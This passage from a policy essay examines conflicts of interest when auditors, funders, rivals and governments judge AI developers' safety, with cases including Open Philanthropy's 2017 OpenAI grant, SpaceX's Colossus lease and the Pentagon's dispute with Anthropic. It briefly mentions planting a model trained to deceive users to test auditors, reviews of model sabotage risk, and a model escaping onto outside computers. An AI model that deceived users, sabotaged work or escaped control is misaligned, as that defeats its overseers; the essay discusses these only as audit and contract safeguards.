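The finding that competition raised ratings is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence that it matters who pays is therefore stronger than the evidence that competition lowers standards.

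### When developers choose their auditors

AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors. The companies that signed the White House Accord will also hire theirs, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

An example shows the effect this choice could have. Suppose half of all auditors are strict and pass 20 percent of careless developers, while the other half are lenient and pass 60 percent. Both kinds pass 90 percent of careful developers. A funder who is initially 50 percent confident that a developer is careful then learns that it has passed.

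| How the developer got its auditor | Careless developers that pass | Funder's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Someone assigned it at random | 40% | 69% |
| Every developer picks a lenient one | 60% | 60% |
| The funder knows that the auditor is strict | 20% | 82% |

A careful developer could gain by choosing a strict auditor, but only if outsiders could tell which auditors were strict. Outsiders can't yet do this, because AI auditors have short records and nobody systematically re-checks their work.

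Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of AI auditors, partly so that the system doesn't depend on a few organisations. More auditors would also give developers more chances to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and propose standard contract terms to discourage companies from shopping around. They also note that even if an auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may believe that future work or access does. The concern about access applies even to METR, which refuses fees but needs developers to let it inside.

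Auditors themselves are asking for rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a cybersecurity assessment firm that, as the article discloses, sells this kind of assurance. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The studies support both concerns, although established firms would also benefit from rules that made it harder for competitors to enter the market.

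The comparison with Gujarat has limits. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Some auditors in Gujarat made up readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same. A more likely problem in AI is an evaluator who reports accurately on uncontroversial questions and avoids awkward ones.

### Rivals, funders, governments and campaigners

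A developer that finds a rival unsafe may win some of the rival's customers. It may also gain more freedom, because judging a rival careless can let OpenAI relax its own safeguards and can release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors. In both cases, the company makes the finding it benefits from, although OpenAI must at least acknowledge any change publicly. Outsiders should give a developer's criticism of a rival more weight if it comes with evidence they can check.

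A *funder* may own part of the developer it is judging. Coefficient Giving's main donors, for example, have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, also co-founded Coefficient Giving and used to run it. Neither fact shows that its judgement is wrong, and the donors may have invested because they already thought Anthropic was careful. But a donor whose shares would lose value if Anthropic stepped aside is badly placed to decide whether it should.

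Brundage and colleagues propose a rule for auditors that funders could also use. The person leading an audit should not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose any they own. The rule doesn't exclude every expert with shares, because many AI experts own them and too few qualified people might remain. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

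*Governments* often want their own country's companies to win. CAISI, the US institute that tests Chinese models, exists partly to advance American leadership in AI, although it has published some results that favour Chinese developers. A government can reasonably treat national origin as a security concern, since a foreign state might force a developer to hand over data. That risk is a reason not to buy the model for a defence ministry, but it doesn't show that the developer is careless.

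Legal barriers make it harder to correct national bias. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. China requires a security assessment before some data can leave the country, and the United States can block deals that would give certain countries access to AI-related data. Each government therefore judges foreign developers on less evidence than it could demand from its own.

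Political loyalty can also distort a government's judgement. President Trump signed the Accord with six companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so his administration has a political interest in showing that the signatories are behaving well. A government that is also a customer may confuse a supplier's obedience with its safety, a danger that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made plain.

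*Scorecard publishers* may be campaigners too. The Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One of the seven reviewers for its AI Safety Index founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, who founded a group called Evitable, describes companies' lack of progress on safety plans as "scandalous" on the Index's page. The page also lists the newspapers and broadcasters that covered earlier editions. Low grades are more newsworthy than reassuring ones, so a publisher that wants attention has a reason to be harsh.

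The Future of Life Institute replies that its panel is independent, that reviewers justify their grades in writing, and that it welcomes corrections. Some reviewers have ties that could instead bias them in favor of AI companies. For example, one regularly advises industry leaders as well as governments.

If two of a domain's four reviewers were harsh and each marked every company a full grade too low, every average would fall by half a point but the ranking would stay the same. That would mislead a reader asking whether any company is safe enough, but not one asking which company is safer. Reviewers who favoured companies that support regulation would be a more serious problem because they could change the ranking. The Index considers companies' positions on regulation, and it advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring theirs into line with their stated commitments to safety. A reader who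 thinks lobbying is weak evidence of how a company handles dangerous models should discount that part of the grade.

### "The world is safer if we lead"

Developers also judge themselves, and the most convenient conclusion for them is that the world is safer if they lead. They usually argue that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, that they are more careful than their rivals, and that a company at the front can influence the others. OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's defence of dropping its pause commitment contain versions of this argument.

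If five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are mistaken, though they needn't be lying. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Employees who own shares in a developer and have spent years building its models are more deeply involved in its interests than an auditor is in a client's.

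The argument also leaves out the risk added by having one more competitor. Let *x* be the chance that the developer causes a catastrophe if it leads, *y* the chance that its rivals do if they lead, and *q* the chance that the developer leads. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, adding *d* to the total risk, competing makes the world safer only when *q*(*y* − *x*) > *d*.

Suppose the risk is 6 percent if the developer wins and 10 percent if a rival wins, and the developer has an even chance of winning. Its participation then lowers the risk only if the extra competition adds less than 2 percentage points. With a 20 percent chance of winning, the limit falls to 0.8 points. A developer that is only slightly safer than its rivals, or unlikely to win, therefore has a weak case for taking part, even if everything it says about its own care is true. Nobody has measured how much risk the extra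 competition adds, and existing scorecards can't reliably separate the leading developers, so judges can easily believe what they hope is true.

A good way to test the argument is to ask the developer what finding would make it change its mind. It might name one of these:

- An evaluator with equal access to both companies finds that a rival detects more of its own models' misconduct.
- The developer's releases repeatedly lead rivals to bring theirs forward.
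- The developer cuts the time it spends on safety tests whenever a competitor catches up.

The developer should write down in advance what finding would make it act, who will judge whether that finding has occurred, and what the company will then do. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar preregistration for audits, so that nobody can choose the standard after seeing the result. Some developers reason that they must keep a lead to set standards, and that if they fall behind, they must catch up to be heard. They reach the same conclusion whatever happens, so no evidence can support it.

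OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause partly met this test because it described a situation in which OpenAI would no longer need to lead, but OpenAI's 2026 principles omit the clause. Amodei has named only a condition for abandoning the whole project, which is that nobody could build AI safely. A rival can't learn from that what evidence would persuade Anthropic that somebody else should lead.

### Which remedies exist for AI

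| Remedy | Evidence for it | Use in AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the auditor | Gujarat, as part of the package | Developers still choose who comes inside, though government institutes can test public models without an invitation |
| Auditors draw their pay from a common pool | Gujarat, and the rise in S&P's ratings after issuers began to pay | METR and Transluce refuse fees from developers, but there is no common pool |
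| A second assessor re-checks the work | Gujarat | METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, but no second evaluator repeats METR's work inside the company |
| Assessors publish their disagreements | An experiment in which informed scrutiny reduced bias | METR has publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's reports, subject to redaction |

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants leaned towards ratings that suited the investors paying them, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own. For AI, this suggests that publishing a disagreement helps most when expert readers can see enough of the evidence to tell who is right, which heavy redaction prevents.

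Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors without relying on the developer, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and payment by insurers. They recommend none yet because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They expect insurers to care about accuracy, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. This is true of ordinary losses, but an insurer has less reason to pay for accuracy about a catastrophe so large that its policy would cover only a fraction of the damage.

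Re-checks may be the easiest remedy to adopt, because they can work on a small scale. Suppose an audit report contains 25 checkable claims, and five of them are wrong. A second evaluator who re-checks five claims at random has a 71 percent chance of finding at least one error. The second evaluator would need the same access as the first, so developers would have to grant it or governments would have to require it.

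For claims that depend on judgement, a regulator could test auditors by secretly planting a known fault, such as a model trained to deceive its users in one unusual situation, and seeing who reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for contracts of this kind, in which the person paying for an inspection changes something at random and checks whether the inspector notices.

More honest reports might still not change how developers behave. The dirtiest factories in Gujarat faced a regulator that could shut off their electricity, but the largest AI companies would hardly notice California's maximum fine of $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks.

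## Cases in which a rival, a funder or a government chose

Between 2017 and 2026, a foundation, a board of directors, a rival company and two US government departments each had to decide how far to trust a leading AI developer. These cases show what evidence people use in real decisions and what they can do if they turn out to be wrong.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit just over a year old. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work.

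The foundation gave its reasons on its grant page, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017). It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it try to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and less from the research it funded. Before deciding, it visited OpenAI's office, spoke to its leaders, and consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations.

It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Friends can tell a funder things a stranger wouldn't hear, such as whether the staff take safety seriously in private, but they also make it harder for the funder to reach an unwelcome conclusion. OpenAI had little to audit in 2017, so the foundation was relying mostly on its judgment of the people there, and it knew some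 of them too well to judge them as an outsider would.

The foundation's main protection was the board seat, which Karnofsky held until 2021, after the three years of funding ended. But other directors can outvote one member, and a board depends on managers to tell it what is happening. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who joined the board in 2021, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

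Whether the grant bought influence is still unclear. While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI adopted its charter, including the stop-and-assist clause. It also created a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. People could credit him with the charter or blame him for not preventing the commercial turn, but they couldn't show what OpenAI would have done without him.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, saw the seat's low price as a warning. The grant equalled only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it was probably getting the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. OpenAI's motive is a guess, but the endorsement has a real downside for the foundation, which can stop paying a grant more easily than it can undo an endorsement that has already helped a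 developer recruit.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, were more pessimistic about board power. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They weren't neutral, since both had lost their seats after a fight with the chief executive, but they had tried to use the powers that a funder hopes to gain from a board seat.

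The personal ties later created a conflict of interest that the foundation could hardly have planned for. The Amodeis left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, so Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, sat on OpenAI's board while his wife helped run a competitor. He left the board in 2021. If the foundation had held a right to appoint directors, it could have named someone to replace him.

### OpenAI's board and Anthropic, November 2023

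OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Within days Reuters reported, citing people briefed on the matter, that the directors had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies, and that Amodei had declined both.

Ilya Sutskever gave the most detailed testimony, in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when the board discussed the proposal on a call with Anthropic's leaders. He said that he had opposed the idea, that other directors were much more supportive, and that it ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

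The accounts conflict on who made the first approach. Reuters' sources said that the board approached Amodei. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, but he also described the proposal as coming from Anthropic. He was recalling a chaotic weekend from two years earlier, and within days of the dismissal he had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. His testimony is good evidence that the call took place but weaker evidence of what each side wanted.

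The directors knew OpenAI from the inside but had no comparable view of Anthropic. The best evidence they are known to have had was a CSET study of costly signals, which Toner co-wrote and published that October. The study compared Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. That comparison was relevant, but it concerned a single decision by a much smaller Anthropic. In his account of the call, Sutskever does not mention any examination of Anthropic's safeguards. The board also had an urgent need unrelated to safety, because it had just removed its chief executive.

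A merger would have been the closest thing yet to one leading developer deferring to another. It would also have been almost impossible to reverse, because the two companies would have combined their staff and exchanged their models. Hiring Amodei as chief executive without a merger would have been formally easier to undo, since a board can dismiss a chief executive. But that power may be of little use in practice. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal because the staff, and investors led by Microsoft, wouldn't accept it, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

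### SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1, May 2026

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that safety had been part of the decision. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they ensured that Claude was good for humanity, and "was impressed". He added that SpaceX would supply computing power to AI companies taking the right steps, and reserved the right to reclaim it if their AI harmed humanity. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he also wrote that "no one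 set off my evil detector". Earlier that year he had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil".

Meetings with executives are weak evidence, especially when the executives badly need what the visitor has to offer. The leaders of a careless developer could impress such a visitor almost as easily as those of a careful one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risk of sabotage by its models were stronger evidence and had already been published, but Musk mentions only the meetings in his posts.

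He also had strong commercial reasons to sign. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reported that Colossus 1 had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, needed, and that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. Renting out the idle capacity would bring in revenue and avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down. Musk was also suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor.

The data centre suited Anthropic better than it suited xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that the data centre combined three kinds of Nvidia chip of different speeds. When a company trains one model across many chips, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at every step, and xAI was reportedly using only 11 percent of its chips' potential. Anthropic mainly wanted more capacity to answer customers' questions, which doesn't require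 the chips to keep pace with one another. Musk said that SpaceX had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a lease through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all. Even an owner who cared nothing about safety would have found this deal attractive. Musk might still have turned away a tenant he considered evil, but the lease doesn't show that he would give up money to support a safer developer.

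The lease also supported xAI through Anthropic's rent. Two months later, the Safety Index ranked xAI seventh of nine developers. Anyone who approved of the lease because it helped a careful company would also have to weigh its help to a less careful one.

#### How much SpaceX can take back

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the terms of the companies' deal through their filings. In June, SpaceX reported in its final prospectus that either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk had said that SpaceX requested the short term. By October the companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic reported that it might spend up to $120.5 billion. The monthly bill would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Neither side could now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

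If Musk had concluded on November 1 that Claude was doing serious harm, SpaceX could have ended the June agreement by about January 30. Under the October terms, ordinary notice would have freed the first block of chips in early April at the earliest, and the second at the end of May. Musk's separate right to reclaim the chips might be faster, but SpaceX didn't file the agreements as exhibits, so the public can't tell whether the contract contains that right or how it defines harm. Anthropic's announcement mentions no safety condition. Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

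The 90-day exit was probably not designed as a safety measure. SpaceX has told investors that its cloud agreements generally include one, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, found a similar exit in a lease to Google worth $920 million a month. In June SpaceX cited the exit as evidence when it argued to the US securities regulator that its business was not substantially dependent on Anthropic.

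That argument became harder to make as the payments grew. In the third quarter, SpaceX posted its first operating profit as a public company, and its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter. At the full October rate, three months without a customer for the chips would cost SpaceX about $9.3 billion. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers. If so, the right to walk away is still credible, but if demand for computing power fell, Musk would have to give up a large share of SpaceX's revenue to act on a safety concern.

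### The Pentagon's choice between Anthropic and OpenAI

Before falling out with Anthropic, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the department had not treated those limits as a security risk.

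That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason is a claim about product safety, made by the company that tested the product, while the second is mainly about politics and rights.

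On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

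Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said it had the same red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that technical safeguards and its staff would help enforce them. Goldman (2026) reports in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Amodei was angry and had just lost a customer to his main competitor, so his opinion is poor evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's description of its own contract isn't independent evidence either.

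#### The evidence against Anthropic

The department set out its whole case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, three days after the public announcements. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors.

In court, the government backed away from its claim about a backdoor, which would be a serious danger. Anthropic showed that it could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the department was using it, and the government did not dispute this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was about trust and rested largely on Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press.

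The department's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Two days after finishing the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. According to a Washington Post story summarised by Goldman, the military was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. By April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

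The department had a legitimate worry, because an army can't rely on a tool if its supplier might object halfway through an operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use of Claude, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The district court accepted that the department was still free to prefer another supplier. That preference is about how much control the customer has, and doesn't show that the rejected model is more dangerous.

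The courts reached different results under different laws, and neither had to decide whether OpenAI's models were safer than Anthropic's. In August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that one designation was arbitrary. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Washington appeals court upheld another designation in September by two votes to one, finding that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in continued use of Claude. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and that the case was still open in November.

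The dispute could make future evidence worse, because a supplier that knows its model is unreliable at some military task now has a reason not to disclose it. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth. By July, Congress was considering a defence spending bill that would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026).

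### The Commerce Department's withdrawal order, June 2026

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on July 1. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

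In principle, this decision was closer to a safety judgement than the Pentagon's, because an advanced model can be dangerous enough to justify keeping it off the market. But it is much harder to establish whether safety evidence drove the decision. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's models had done something in a test that OpenAI's had not, or whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

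The order cost Anthropic 19 days of sales of its best products, but it was easier to reverse than the Pentagon's ban. A short suspension can be reasonable when officials have alarming but incomplete evidence, because it gives them time to run more tests. If nobody explains what changed before the models returned, the suspension protects the public less, and competitors can't learn which safeguard to copy.

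### Which terms protected the chooser

None of the five choosers is known to have relied on an independent comparison of the developers' safety. The Pentagon came closest to having relevant evidence because it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months, but its decision contradicted its findings. Well-documented cases may be unrepresentative, because the records come from lawsuits and quarrels, not from careful buyers who quietly test two models. But they include some of the largest decisions of this kind.

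| Chooser | Evidence known to have informed the choice | Main protection against a mistake | Weakness of that protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Visits, conversations and advisers, some of whom worked at OpenAI | A board seat | Other directors could outvote it, and it belonged to one person |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Knowledge of OpenAI, and one director's published research | None, if the merger had gone ahead | – |
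| SpaceX, 2026 | A week of meetings with senior staff | 90 days' notice, and a claimed right to reclaim the chips | Notice can't start until 2027, and leaving would be expensive |
| Pentagon, 2026 | A four-page memorandum about trust | A six-month phase-out, and its own tests of each new model | It did not use those tests to justify the ban |
| Commerce Department, 2026 | Not public | It could lift the order quickly | Outsiders can't tell why it did |

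A right to leave a deal protects its holder only while the holder can afford to use it. SpaceX could at first leave on fairly short notice, then accepted a longer commitment as the rent rose. It could have kept more of its freedom by leasing part of the site to other tenants or setting a different renewal date for each block of chips. Open Philanthropy could have tied each year's $10 million to a specific result, such as an outside review of OpenAI's safety work, although OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges and might have refused.

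Conditions are useful only if somebody can tell when the other side has broken them. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon were specific, but the company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. SpaceX may be able to enforce Musk's condition by reclaiming the chips, but "harm humanity" could cover a great deal or almost nothing. A better lease clause would name the events that allow the owner to act, such as a model's escape onto outside computers, and let an evaluator with inside access decide whether one had occurred.

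A board seat gives a funder a vote, and an embedded evaluator gives it information, so neither can replace the other. Toner had a vote but learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. METR's staff at Anthropic can see internal test results but can't stop a release. A funder that wanted both could ask for a seat on the committee that approves releases and for a guarantee that the committee receives the evaluator's unredacted report.

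The Pentagon's procedure for approving models may be the most useful precedent. Before the military received each new version of Claude, the department and outside cloud companies tested it, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The approved model could not change unless the department accepted a replacement. These checks addressed much of the danger that Michael's memorandum described, without requiring anyone to decide whether Amodei was trustworthy. They would work equally well for OpenAI's models. They wouldn't help a developer decide whether to step aside for a rival, because nobody can test models that the rival hasn't built yet.
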